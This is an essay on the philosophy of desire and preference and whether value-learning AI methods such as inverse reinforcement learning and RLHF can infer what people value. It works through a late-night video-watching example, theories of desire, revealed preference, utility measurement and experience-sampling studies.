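# Whether human desires can be treated as empirical facts from which a learning system could infer what people value

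## The question and its terms: desire, preference and value

Value learning is the branch of AI research that tries to build systems that infer what people value from data, rather than relying on programmers to specify it. Much of this work starts from desires, on the reasoning that a desire is a fact about a person's psychology, so a machine should be able to learn about it from evidence, as it does with other facts. Philosophers and economists were arguing about parts of this reasoning long before anyone built such systems. They disagree about what desires are, how well anyone can measure them, and whether knowing all of a person's desires would be enough to know what she values.

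An invented case helps to keep these questions apart. A woman gets into bed at half past ten and opens a short-video app. At eleven she dismisses a bedtime reminder that she set some weeks earlier, and she keeps watching until one. The next day she tells a colleague she had wanted to sleep. Suppose a computer system has a record of every swipe, the dismissed reminder, the remark to the colleague and even her pulse. What should it conclude she values?

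It could conclude that she values the videos, since she chose another one perhaps two hundred times in a row, or that she values sleep, since she set the reminder and later said so. Or she might care about something else, such as having a couple of hours when nobody asks anything of her.

### Four terms

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be in a state of mind that tends to affect how a person acts, feels and thinks. In the entry's example, Nora wants tea and will typically make herself a cup. If she can't have one straight away, she will feel the urge, find the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and keep thinking about it. Tea will also seem like a good idea to her. Theories of desire differ over which of these effects, if any, makes the state a desire, but the list is enough to work with. Going by that list,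 the viewer desires the next video at half past twelve, because she reaches for it and it holds her attention. People often have two desires that they cannot satisfy together, and she may well desire sleep at the same moment, if the thought of the alarm clock keeps coming back and she feels bad about the hour.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective evaluation of one thing relative to another, of the form "A prefers X to Y", and separates it from the impersonal claim that X is better than Y. "Sleep is better than another hour of videos" is an evaluation that people can dispute, while "She ranks sleep above another hour of videos" is a report about her, and its truth doesn't depend on the merits of sleep. The distinction matters for value learning because a system that learns from people's preferences uses reports about people as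 its data.

Economists speak of revealed preference when they infer a person's preferences from her choices. In 1938 Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without mentioning mental states. On his definition, the viewer's case is not puzzling, because she preferred the videos and her remark the next day is just another piece of behaviour. Economists have largely not adopted this definition. It makes it impossible to choose one option while preferring another, which is what she seems to be telling her colleague she did.

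A person values what she cares about and stands by. Like desiring, valuing is a fact about her psychology, but it requires more than desire, since someone can crave cigarettes for twenty years without valuing smoking. A viewer still watching at half past twelve at night may value her health, or being in charge of her own evenings, without thinking about either at the time.

Something is valuable if it is good or worth wanting, whether or not anyone wants it. The viewer could stand by her late nights after long reflection and still be wrong about them. Her remark the next morning could also be wrong, however responsible it sounds. Perhaps it is only what tired people say to colleagues, and the two hours did her more good than sleep would have.

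### How value learning works

The usual way to build an AI system is to write down an objective and have the machine pursue it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the standard model and argues that it fails outside the laboratory because people can rarely specify what they want completely and correctly. His main example is social media feeds. He argues that a feed whose objective is clicks will come to change its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. He cites only a magazine article he co-wrote, so it is safer to read this claim as a prediction about such objectives than as a measured effect.

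In Russell's alternative, the machine's only aim is to realise human preferences. It is uncertain at first about what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

In outline, the designers of a value-learning system collect a person's choices, ratings or sentences as data. They then adopt a choice model, which is an assumption about how someone with given desires would behave, including the mistakes she would make. An algorithm searches for the reward function that makes the person's actual behaviour most probable under this model. The reward function gives each outcome a number, and the system uses these numbers as a proxy for what she wants.

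The most common choice model in the field, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain, is Boltzmann rationality:

$$P(c) \propto \exp\left(\beta\, \mathbb{E}[U(c)]\right)$$

Here $P(c)$ is the probability that the person makes choice $c$, and $\mathbb{E}[U(c)]$ is its expected utility to her. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she prefers. When $\beta$ is zero she chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows she comes closer to always choosing the option with the highest expected utility.

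At half past twelve, the viewer can play the next video ($v$) or stop and sleep ($s$). Under the model, the odds that she plays it are $\exp(\beta[U(v)-U(s)])$. If she plays on nine nights out of ten over a month, the odds are 9 to 1, so $\beta[U(v)-U(s)] = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. Because this figure is positive, the system assigns the videos a higher reward than sleep. The calculation does not include her remark to the colleague. Researchers have extended the model to stated preferences and other utterances, so a designer could add the remark as further data, but would then have to decide how far to trust it relative to her choices.

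Inverse reinforcement learning is one of the two main forms of value learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions, receives a numerical reward for each result, and learns to get higher rewards. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the rewards from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, define it as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Two of their three algorithms are for an observer who knows what the agent would do in every situation, and the third is for the more realistic case in which the observer has only a finite record of behaviour. Optimality is a strong assumption to make about people, and models such as Boltzmann rationality relax it. Ng and Russell also point out that many different reward functions fit the same behaviour.

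Russell and others later developed a two-sided version, the assistance game. A person and a robot act together, and the robot tries to maximise a payoff that, in the basic version, only the person knows. The robot starts with a probability for each payoff she might have and revises these probabilities as they interact. The person can choose actions that teach the robot what she wants. If the viewer skips a clip she quite likes because she wants the app to stop offering that kind, she is playing something like an assistance game, even if the app's designers haven't allowed for it.

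The other main form, learning from human ratings, is behind most current chatbots. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, describe the procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two answers from a language model and mark the better one. Developers train a second model, the preference model, on these comparisons, then use its scores as the reward for further training the language model. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call this the dominant approach to alignment, though developers also use other techniques and disclose little about the mix.

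A comparison of this kind records which answer the rater preferred, but not why or how strongly. The method also treats all feedback alike, whether it comes from a deep moral commitment or a passing taste. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale looked at what people ask for when they can write freely, using short answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49 per cent, but some respondents meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views aired. These answers were brief and unreflective, so they don't record anyone's considered values either, but they contain distinctions that a choice between two answers leaves out.

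Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that both forms of value learning treat a person's behaviour as an approximate attempt to maximise a sum of rewards over time. They find a similar assumption in research on recommender systems, where many papers treat the item a user is most likely to engage with as the one she finds most rewarding. A system built that way would infer that the late-night viewer wants more videos.

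### The argument in four premises

The case for reading what people value off their desires runs like this:

1. Desires are real states of people.
2. They leave traces that others can observe and measure.
3. Enough traces fix which desires a person has.
4. Her desires, or an identifiable subset of them, fix what she values.

So a system with enough data could infer what she values.

One can accept the first two premises and doubt the third, because the viewer's swipes, pulse and remark are all traces that may fit several different sets of desires. One can also accept the first three and doubt the fourth, because a complete list of her desires, ranked by strength, might not show which of them she stands by. The fourth premise depends largely on the words "identifiable subset". If not all passing urges belong to what a person values, something has to mark out the desires that do, and the argument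 works only if a system can detect that mark.

Researchers accept these premises to varying degrees. Russell's principle that behaviour is the ultimate source of information about preferences is weaker than the third premise, since even the best source can fall short. Something close to the fourth premise appears in current practice. In *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, Li (2026) finds that alignment methods tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, so a machine that matches people's preferences is supposed to match their values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, who reject much of this outlook, describe it as a cluster of views that researchers sometimes endorse openly and sometimes take for granted.

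The conclusion is about what a system could know, and the claim that the system should act on this knowledge needs a separate defence. A phone might have conclusive evidence that its owner values sleep, but it would not follow that the phone should lock itself at eleven, because she might also value deciding for herself when to sleep. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that machines can infer some of a person's values from others, because human values are rationally coherent. It then gives the example of someone who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. Even if a machine correctly infers that he values smoking, whether it should help him smoke is still an open question, which the paper leaves to engineers and philosophers to work out together.

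### Six things a system could follow

Anyone who wants the system to act has to say what it should act on. Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at the AI company DeepMind, distinguishes six things that designers could align an AI system with. The right-hand column applies each to the viewer.

| Target | What the system does | The viewer's night |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What she tells it to do | Shows the reminder at eleven and drops it when she dismisses it |
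| Expressed intentions | What she means it to do | Perhaps reminds her again, since she set the reminder to get to bed |
| Revealed preferences | What her behaviour shows she prefers | Plays the next video |
| Informed preferences or desires | What she would want if she were rational and informed | Stops, if a clear view of the next day would change her mind |
| Interests | What is objectively best for her | Encourages sleep, if rest is better for her, whatever she says |
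| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines this | Follows principles about how a feed may treat anyone's attention |

"Values" in the last row means moral principles, which is wider than what one person cares about and stands by. Gabriel favours this target, partly because principles can combine the other five and limit them.

In a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Iason Gabriel on Foundational Philosophical Questions in AI Alignment* (2020), Gabriel uses film recommendations to show why it matters which aim a system serves. A system that served a person's current first-order preferences would keep her hooked on stimulating, low-quality films that she enjoys. One that served her second-order desires, meaning her desires about what sort of person to be, would start to recommend art-house films if she wanted to be more highbrow. A system that served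 her interests might offer cooking or self-improvement programmes, and one that aimed to strengthen her moral judgment might offer films on factory farming or climate change. The recommendations differ even though the person and her viewing history are the same. These four aims do not match the list of six row by row, since second-order desires have no row of their own, but the same point applies to that list.

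Desires and preferences have drawn more research than the other targets because they seem possible to observe and measure. If choices reveal preferences, a machine can collect large amounts of evidence itself and even quantify how much a person wants something. Economists were similarly drawn to preferences over a century ago, when Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists should confine themselves to rankings because nobody could measure amounts of pleasure accurately.

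A second apparent advantage of learning from desires is that the designer doesn't need a moral theory. She need not decide whether happiness matters more than duty, or impose her answer on people who disagree. Gabriel doubts that this advantage is real, because he thinks no number of facts about what people want can settle what a system ought to do. The viewer's case raises an earlier difficulty, because the designer must choose which evidence counts before she has any data about the viewer. If she trains the system on swipes, it will recommend another video, but if she trains it on next-day remarks, it will suggest going to bed.

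## What kind of fact a desire is

Philosophers have given at least half a dozen accounts of what a desire is. Which account is right determines what evidence bears on the viewer's desires, and the argument's first premise, that desires are real states of people, means something different under each one. In most of these accounts, the essence of desire is one of its familiar effects, such as acting or enjoying.

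### Dispositions to act

The most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ties desire to action. In its simplest form, a creature desires a state of affairs if it is disposed to act in ways that bring it about. A disposition can go unexercised, so someone lying on the sofa can want a mango without getting up, because she would get one if it were less trouble. But the definition is too broad, since a woman who stutters is disposed to act in ways that produce stuttering and has no desire to stutter.

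Michael Smith's version adds belief. To desire p is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring p about. Janet would go to the fridge if she thought it held a mango, and to the shop if she thought the fridge was empty. A stutter doesn't change with a person's beliefs in this way. So on Smith's theory an observer has to watch how behaviour changes when beliefs change. Seeing what the viewer does when the app crashes would help more to show whether she wants the videos than logging another hundred swipes. It would be good evidence of a desire if she looked for the same clips elsewhere, but if she put the phone down and fell asleep, the swiping may have been closer to a tic.

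Dennis Stampe found a counterexample to the view that wanting something is being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and the belief itself makes him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Some philosophers respond by defining desire as a state whose biological function is to produce action. The player's belief causes the fault, but that is not its function, so on this definition he doesn't count as wanting to double fault.

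Smith's definition also seems to leave out some desires. Someone might want pi to be a rational number, or want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in her favour regardless of what she does. She can't help bring about any of these by acting. Defenders of the theory can call them wishes and keep the word "desire" for the rest, which may be a fair classification. But people care a good deal about things beyond their control, and a system that looked only for dispositions to act would miss those concerns.

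A harder case for value learning comes from Warren Quinn, who imagined a man disposed to switch on every radio he meets. The man doesn't enjoy it, doesn't want to hear anything and sees no good in it. Quinn's intuition is that the man has no desire to turn on radios, and Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, report that some current philosophers share it. Unlike a stutterer, the man would presumably adapt his behaviour to his beliefs, for example by looking for the switch. If the viewer is likewise disposed to play the next clip without enjoying it or seeing any good in it, the app will record the same swipes as it would for someone who is enjoying herself.

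### Pleasure, goodness, attention and learning

Unlike Smith, who ties desire to action, Galen Strawson ties it to feeling. On a pleasure-based theory, to desire p is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming that p and displeasure in its seeming that not-p. Strawson argues that there could be creatures who never had any capacity to act but were glad or sorry about how things went, and that they would seem to have desires. Some people with neurological injuries may be in a similar condition. An observer would look for signs of feeling when the person learns whether p is true, so a wish about a committee's decision presents no special problem.

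The main objection to identifying desire with pleasure is that pleasure looks like an effect of desire. If people feel pleasure because they are getting what they want, the wanting must be something other than the pleasure. Carolyn Morillo identifies pleasure with the release of dopamine in the brain's reward system. She takes this release to be the origin of action as well, and so concludes that episodes of pleasure are desires. Critics reply that the reward system may be only one cause of pleasure, and cite rats that still enjoy tastes after losing that system.

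Peter Carruthers argues in the recent *Pleasure and Desire* that a desire is a representation with pleasure built into it. On his account, when someone imagines an outcome, valuation networks in the brain respond with some degree of pleasure or displeasure, which becomes part of the representation. Many philosophers instead explain pleasure in terms of desire, as an experience one wants to have or continue. Carruthers answers that people enjoy finishing an onerous task but rarely want the finishing to continue. He also holds that some pleasure is unconscious, as with the signals about sugar and fat that the gut sends to the brain. If so, an honest report of what someone feels can leave out part of what she desires.

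Other theories treat desire as a kind of evaluation. The simplest, which Socrates may have held, is that to desire p is to believe that p is good. This explains why a parent's judgment that it would be good to attend a school meeting can seem enough to get her there, and it would mean that an observer could learn about people's desires largely by asking them what they think is good. But at half past twelve the viewer may firmly believe that sleep would be good and not feel drawn to it at all. Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid this problem by holding that to desire something is for it to appear good. Appearances can differ from beliefs, as when a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. On their view, the observer needs evidence of how sleep seems to the viewer at the time, and her considered opinion of it is only an indirect guide.

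Rats are a problem for both versions. They seem to want to get away from cats, yet it is hard to believe that a rat represents anything as good. If rats can have desires without representing anything as good, it is unclear why people could not.

T. M. Scanlon describes a kind of desire that consists in attention. Someone desires p in this sense if the thought of p keeps occurring to her in a favourable light, so that her attention goes insistently to considerations that seem to count in its favour. Observing such a desire would require finding out what she keeps thinking about. Scanlon offers only a sufficient condition, and it fits desires that are active at the moment better than those a person has while thinking about other things. Ben, for example, may want new skates for two or three months but spend little of that time thinking about them.

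The definition also covers only a rather narrow kind of attention. If Katie wants Ohio State to win a football game, she will notice the score and overhear people discussing the match, but neither is a reason for Ohio State to win. A video app can measure how long someone watches a clip, but this is different from measuring whether her attention goes to apparent reasons for watching it.

The least intuitive theory is Timothy Schroeder's, which develops an idea of Fred Dretske's. It holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning, the unconscious process in which rewarding outcomes shape later behaviour. Schroeder argues that the dopamine system produces this learning and is the common cause of the action, pleasure and attention that people associate with desire. To find out what a person desires, an observer would therefore check which outcomes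 change the person's later habits, or look at the learning signal itself. The theory explains how a mother's desire for her child's welfare can stay as strong when she is half asleep, although it moves her less. But it implies that a creature unable to move or feel could desire sunny days if representations of sunshine drove its learning. Schroeder has to say that research into what desires are can overrule the ordinary idea that they have to do with acting and feeling.

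### Direction of fit

Whichever theory is right, it can seem odd to call a desire a fact, because desires don't describe anything. Philosophers since Elizabeth Anscombe have said that desires and beliefs have opposite directions of fit. A belief, like a statement, should change if it doesn't match the world, whereas an unmet desire, like a command, would be satisfied by a change in the world. If the viewer believes it is eleven when it is half past twelve, she has made a mistake, but she makes no mistake by wanting to be asleep when she is awake. Philosophers still disagree about what direction of fit literally means. One proposal is that the world *ought* to conform to desires, and another is that desires *tend to cause* the world to conform.

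There are facts about desires, even though desires themselves are neither true nor false. The command "Shut the window" is also neither true nor false, but whether a teacher said it is a matter of fact. Likewise, a system that records "she wants to sleep" about a viewer has recorded a claim that may be false. Her being awake doesn't make her desire mistaken, though it could be evidence about whether she has it.

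Carruthers rejects the usual contrast between beliefs and desires. He argues that a desire can be correct or incorrect, much as a belief can, because the pleasure in it carries information about adaptive value. He grants that the automatic urge to act that comes with a desire has the world-to-mind direction of fit, as do the intentions people form after weighing their desires. If he is right, a desire can misrepresent the world, but it is still a fact that the person has it. A desire that is correct in his sense could also be for something not worth wanting, because being adaptive is different from being valuable.

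### Could desires be beliefs?

If desires were beliefs about what is good, a system could learn them in the way it learns people's opinions. David Lewis used decision theory to argue that they can't be. *Desire-as-Belief Implies Opinionation or Indifference* gives a compact statement of his target. To each proposition $A$ there corresponds another, $A^\circ$ (pronounced "A halo"), which one can read as "$A$ is good", and the expected value of $A$ equals the probability of $A^\circ$:

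$$V(A) = P(A^\circ)$$

So a rational person wants $A$ exactly as much as she is confident that $A$ is good. Lewis also assumed Invariance, the condition that learning that $A$ is true doesn't change how much one desires it. Together these imply that learning $A$ must leave her confidence in $A^\circ$ where it was:

$$P(A^\circ \mid A) = P(A^\circ)$$

This has to stay true whatever else she learns, but an invented example shows that it won't. Let $A$ be "I am asleep by eleven tonight". The viewer gives $A$ and $A^\circ$ a probability of one half each and treats them as independent, so the four combinations of true and false are equally likely. She then learns that at least one of the two is true. Three combinations remain, and $A^\circ$ is true in two of them, so her confidence in it, and therefore her desire, rises to two thirds. If she then learns that $A$ is true, two combinations remain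 and $A^\circ$ is true in one, so her desire would have to fall to one half. Invariance rules out that change, because all she has learned is that $A$ is true.

One reply is to give up Invariance. *Desire, expectation, and invariance* argues that the condition is inconsistent with the standard formulation of the decision theory that Lewis assumed. Another reason to doubt it is that, as Lauria and Deonna note, philosophers since Plato have commonly held that people can't desire what they already have. For example, someone who wants to climb Etna stops wanting to once she has climbed it. But giving up Invariance doesn't rescue the simple thesis, because *Desire, expectation, and invariance* also refutes, without assuming the condition, every version on which there are only two levels of goodness.

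Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, defends a claim close to the thesis, that a rational person desires something to the extent of its expected goodness, the probability-weighted average of how good it might be. This is consistent with decision theory, and Broome thinks both sides of the dispute should accept it. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explore a different response to Lewis's argument, that how good something is may depend partly on the agent's own state of mind. Some philosophers hoped to avoid the argument by switching to causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they would bring about, but Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, argues that versions of it still apply.

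Broome's thesis is about rational people, which limits its use for value learning. A system could use his formula to work out a rational person's desires from her beliefs about goodness. But the viewer at half past twelve may not be rational, and if she isn't, her beliefs about goodness would not reveal what she wants.

### An inner state or the best reading of a person

Some philosophers hold a holistic theory, on which having a desire means having enough of the usual features, such as acting, enjoying, thinking the thing good and attending to it. The stutterer and the tennis player have too few. The theory's weak point is that holists usually leave "enough" vague. Suppose the viewer reaches for each clip and can't take her eyes off it, but no longer enjoys it and thinks it a waste of time. On this theory, it is unclear whether she wants the next one.

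Agnieszka Jaworska's account of caring about a person has a similar structure, although she doesn't present it as a theory of desire. Caring about someone includes acting for their welfare for its own sake, feeling good or bad as they do well or badly, and fearing for them when they are in danger. If what people value has this structure, it will appear as a pattern across many situations, and any single choice will be weak evidence of it.

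Holists also disagree about what a desire is a state of, and this disagreement matters most for a learning system. Functionalists such as Lewis say that a desire is an inner state that plays enough of the causal roles on the list. Interpretationists such as Donald Davidson say that it is a state of the whole person. She has the desire because general principles for interpreting anyone, applied to her behaviour, justify attributing it to her. One such principle is to read people as choosing means that suit their ends. Philosophers call the general policy of reading people as making sense a principle of charity.

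Suppose two accounts fit everything anyone has recorded about the viewer. The first says she wants the videos, has no wish to sleep, and was being polite to her colleague. The second says she wants to sleep and swipes out of habit. A functionalist will say that the accounts differ about something inside her and that at most one is right. Better evidence might show which, but if nobody ever obtains it, there is still a fact about what she wants that nobody knows. An interpretationist will ask which account makes better sense of her life as a whole, and will say that if both do so equally well given all the evidence there could be, the system has not missed any further fact about what she wants.

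Functionalists and interpretationists also treat the choice model differently. To a functionalist, Boltzmann rationality is a hypothesis about how the viewer's desires cause her behaviour, and psychologists could show that it is false. To an interpretationist, she must broadly make sense to count as having desires at all, so no experiment could show that her desires and behaviour are unrelated. But a person can make sense overall without fitting the Boltzmann formula, so interpretationism gives that formula no special support.

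The reminder is a smaller example. Once an interpretationist has ascribed to the viewer a desire for sleep and a belief that reminders help, she can also ascribe a desire for the reminder, because that follows from reading the viewer as consistent. A functionalist who ascribes it is claiming that some reasoning in the viewer's mind, perhaps unconscious, led from the desire for sleep to the desire for the reminder.

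Interpretationists can still hold that desires are more than a matter of opinion, since most readings of a person are plainly bad. But someone has to decide what makes one reading better than another. Two systems with the same data but different standards could ascribe different desires to the viewer without either being wrong about anything she did.

### Preferences in economics

Economists have a similar dispute about preferences. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, define mentalism as the view that preferences are real mental phenomena, with the same standing as electrons and other things that scientists can't observe directly. They define behaviourism as the view that preferences are only re-descriptions of how people behave. If Franz leaves his office to buy a cappuccino, a mentalist says he went because he preferred to drink coffee and believed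 the café had some. A behaviourist says "Franz prefers coffee" summarises such trips.

Dietrich and List defend mentalism against the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who argued in 2008 for a "mindless economics" in which only choices count as evidence and two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory. Dietrich and List reply that this confuses the evidence for a theory with its subject matter. Archaeologists study old pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. The range of evidence can also grow as instruments improve, and Dietrich and List see no reason in principle to exclude verbal reports or physiological data from economics. Scientists generally accept that things exist if their best theories can't do without them, so economists should accept preferences if their best theories of choice require them. Dietrich and List place preferences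 at a higher, psychological level of explanation rather than identifying them with brain processes, so on their view a brain scan could be evidence of a preference without showing the preference itself.

Their argument depends on the claim that good theories of choice need preferences as mental states. Thoma (2021) denies this in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Like Samuelson, she defines preference by choice, actual or hypothetical. In her example, she drinks coffee at breakfast one day and tea the next, though both are available each time. Her flatmate explains that Thoma prefers the taste of coffee but wanted to stay calm for an important meeting on the second day.

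A formal model with only two options, "coffee" and "tea", can't consistently represent her choosing coffee on one day and tea on another. She was not indifferent, since on each day she would have accepted a little inconvenience to get the drink she chose, so the model implies that she strictly prefers each drink to the other. To remove the contradiction, the flatmate has to describe the options in more detail. "Tea" becomes "tea before a meeting", and the description should perhaps also include how good the tea is, whether the milk is running out, and whether there is a tea drinker present whom she wants to impress. Thoma doubts that people have mental attitudes to options this detailed. A person who weighs taste against calm may simply choose, without first forming an attitude to the combination.

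Thoma's targets include Daniel Hausman, who understands preference as a total comparative evaluation, meaning a ranking of options by everything the person finds relevant. A mentalist can answer that every model simplifies, and that the options need only be as detailed as the question requires. The flatmate might need to distinguish only two kinds of morning, and Thoma quite plausibly has an attitude to tea on meeting days.

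Thoma's interpretation has the advantage of generality. People choose from habit, impulse, duty or careful thought, and a model that leaves out the causes of choice can cover all of these, and even the choices of pigeons. But it can't leave out the mind altogether, and Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts a limited mentalism about how to describe the options. For example, someone who takes the stairs because she wrongly thinks the lift is broken has not shown that she prefers stairs to a working lift. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, finds it surprising that the theory has survived so much criticism, and counts Thoma among several philosophers who have recently offered new arguments for it.

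Thoma thinks broader desires, such as wanting to taste coffee or to stay calm, do explain choices, and that researchers can infer them from patterns of preference. If the same holds for value learning, a reward function fitted to the viewer's swipes summarises her choices, and finding out what she wants takes a further step.

### Which theories support the first premise

Smith, Strawson, Oddie, Schroeder and the functionalists can all accept that desires are real states, which a person is in whether or not anyone ascribes them to her. They disagree about which states these are, and that could affect whether the viewer counts as wanting the next clip. At half past twelve she is disposed to play it, and each clip may be strengthening the habit, but she may be getting little pleasure from watching, and it may not seem good to her at all. A designer who claims that a system has discovered what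 she wants is relying on one of these theories, most likely the action-based one. Lauria and Deonna observe that standard economic models of decision-making build on that theory and that philosophers rarely defend it in detail.

Interpretationists can accept the premise in a weaker sense. On their view, there are facts about what the viewer wants, but these depend partly on standards of good interpretation, which a system can't observe in her behaviour. Behaviourism about preference doesn't support the premise. A pattern of choices is a fact about the viewer, and it may be all that an app needs to predict her next swipe. But the argument's second premise is that desires leave traces in what people do, so a desire can't be just a summary of those traces.

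## How desires are measured

Value learning requires evidence of how strong a desire is, as well as evidence that it exists. If someone watching videos late at night wants both to see the next one and to sleep, a system acting for her would need to estimate how much she wants each.

Philosophers usually define the strength of a desire by its power over action, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. One desire is stronger than another if, all else being equal, a person who thinks she can satisfy either but not both would act on the first. Under other theories of desire, strength could be how much pleasure getting the thing would seem to bring, how good the thing seems, or how much the desire drives learning. Depending on the theory, a researcher might look for strength in choices, in what people say about their feelings, or in brain signals, and these measures may not agree.

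### Choices between gambles

A ranking gives the order of options but not the distances between them. Suppose the viewer ranks four evenings. Her first choice has two hours to herself and a full night's sleep. Her second has the sleep without the two hours ($B$), her third has the two hours without the sleep ($C$), and her last has neither. Scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fit this ranking, but so do 100, 3, 2 and 1.

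John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 how to get distances out of rankings, by having the person rank gambles as well as sure outcomes. In the procedure known as the standard gamble, the researcher gives the worst evening a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. The viewer then chooses between $B$ for certain and a gamble that yields the best evening with probability $p$ and the worst evening otherwise. She will take the gamble if $p$ is nearly 1 and refuse it if $p$ is nearly 0. If she is indifferent when $p$ is 70 per cent, then

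$$u(B) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$$

Suppose the same procedure gives $C$ a utility of 0.4. We can now use the two utilities to predict a choice she has not yet made. A coin toss between $C$ and the best evening has an expected utility of $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.7$, so she should find it exactly as good as $B$. This is because we can replace $C$ in the coin toss with the 40 per cent gamble that she likes equally well. The gamble then contributes a 20 per cent chance of the best evening and the other side of the coin contributes 50 per cent. The total is 70 per cent, the same chance that she found exactly as good as $B$. If she prefers $B$ to the coin toss, these utilities do not describe her preferences.

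The method works for anyone who treats a two-stage gamble like a single gamble with the same overall odds and whose preferences meet four conditions, or axioms:

1. Completeness: of any two options, including gambles, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity: if she prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, she prefers $X$ to $Z$, and the same goes for indifference.
3. Continuity: if she prefers $X$ to $Y$ and $Y$ to $Z$, there is some gamble between $X$ and $Z$ that she likes exactly as much as $Y$.
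4. Independence: if she prefers $X$ to $Y$, she also prefers a gamble that yields $X$ or some third thing to a gamble that yields $Y$ or that third thing at the same odds.

Continuity guarantees that a point like the 70 per cent one exists, and independence is what allowed the substitution in the coin toss.

Her choices do not determine where the scale starts or how large its units are. If $u$ describes her preferences, so does $u' = au + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit both describe temperature. With $a = 50$ and $b = 20$, the four evenings score 70, 55, 40 and 20. $B$ had 1.75 times the utility of $C$ on the first scale but has about 1.4 times on this one, so these ratios do not measure how many times as much she wants one evening as another. On both scales, though, the step from $C$ to $B$ is as large as the step from $B$ to the best evening.

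For the same reason, the numbers can't be compared between people. Suppose an app must choose one film for the viewer and her flatmate. The viewer's utilities are 0.7 for a comedy and 0 for a thriller, and her flatmate's are 0 and 0.5. The comedy has the higher total. But the flatmate's choices fit equally well if the app doubles all his numbers, and then the thriller has the higher total. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that economists were already arguing in the 1950s about whether utility measures welfare in a way that can be compared between people or only represents each person's ranking.

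Even for one person, the standard gamble may measure something besides the strength of her desires. Psychologists have found that people misjudge high and low probabilities. If the viewer treats a 70 per cent chance as if it were 60 per cent, the procedure will put $B$ at 0.7 when the correct value is 0.6. If she dislikes gambling, she will demand better odds before giving up $B$, and this will look like a stronger desire for $B$. A defender of the method can reply that utility in this theory is whatever number predicts her choices under risk. That reply is consistent, but the defender can then no longer claim that the number measures how much she wants something when no risk is involved.

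Completeness is also doubtful. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither without being indifferent. If she were indifferent, an extra hundred euros a year in the second country should make her prefer it, but if she can't compare the two lives, she may still prefer neither. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments indicating that people do have such gaps in their preferences. These gaps tend not to show up in a record of choices, because a person who has to choose will pick something.

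Few everyday choices resemble the standard gamble. Each swipe in a video app is a gamble on an unseen clip, but nobody knows what odds the viewer thinks she has. This is one reason designers use choice models such as Boltzmann rationality, which infers the strength of a desire from how consistently a person picks one option over another. The standard gamble measures strength by the risks a person would take to get an option, and the two measures could disagree.

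### Asking people what they want

Researchers can also ask people about their desires. Because people forget most of their passing desires, *Everyday Temptations* (Hofmann, Baumeister and colleagues, 2012) used experience sampling, in which participants answer questions at random moments in daily life. For a week, 205 adults in and around the German city of Würzburg carried a BlackBerry that signalled seven times a day, at a random moment in each two-hour block.

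At each signal, participants reported whether they were feeling a desire or had felt one in the previous half hour. If so, they picked its type from a list of 15, such as food, sleep, media or work, and rated its strength from 0 to 7, where 7 meant irresistible. They also reported whether they had tried to resist it, whether they had acted on it at least to some extent, and how much it conflicted with their personal goals. They completed 92 per cent of the questionnaires, which is high for such an intrusive method.

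Participants reported 7,827 desires. They had a current desire at half of the signals they answered, and the average strength was 4.1. About 47 per cent of the desires conflicted at least mildly with another goal, and participants rated about 20 per cent as quite or highly conflicting. They tried to resist 42 per cent of the desires and acted on 48 per cent.

Participants rated the strength of each desire separately from how much it conflicted with their goals, and Hofmann and colleagues found that the correlation between the two ratings was almost exactly zero. People wanted things that clashed with their goals about as strongly as things that didn't, so even a perfect measure of strength would not have identified the conflicting desires.

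A record of behaviour alone would miss many of the desires that participants reported. When participants did not try to resist a desire, they acted on it about 70 per cent of the time. Hofmann and colleagues presume that outside obstacles, such as a lack of opportunity, account for the rest. When participants did resist, they acted 17 per cent of the time. The rated strength of a desire affected whether participants acted on it only when they resisted it. They acted on an estimated 26 per cent of resisted desires rated 7, compared with 11 per cent of those rated 1.

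This makes it risky to infer how strongly people want something from how often they do it. Participants acted on 82 per cent of unresisted desires when they were alone and 73 per cent when others were present, although their desires were equally strong. An observer who saw only the behaviour might conclude that people want things less when they have company. The evidence is still consistent with the view that a stronger desire is one with more power over action, because that definition compares two desires in equal circumstances, and everyday circumstances vary.

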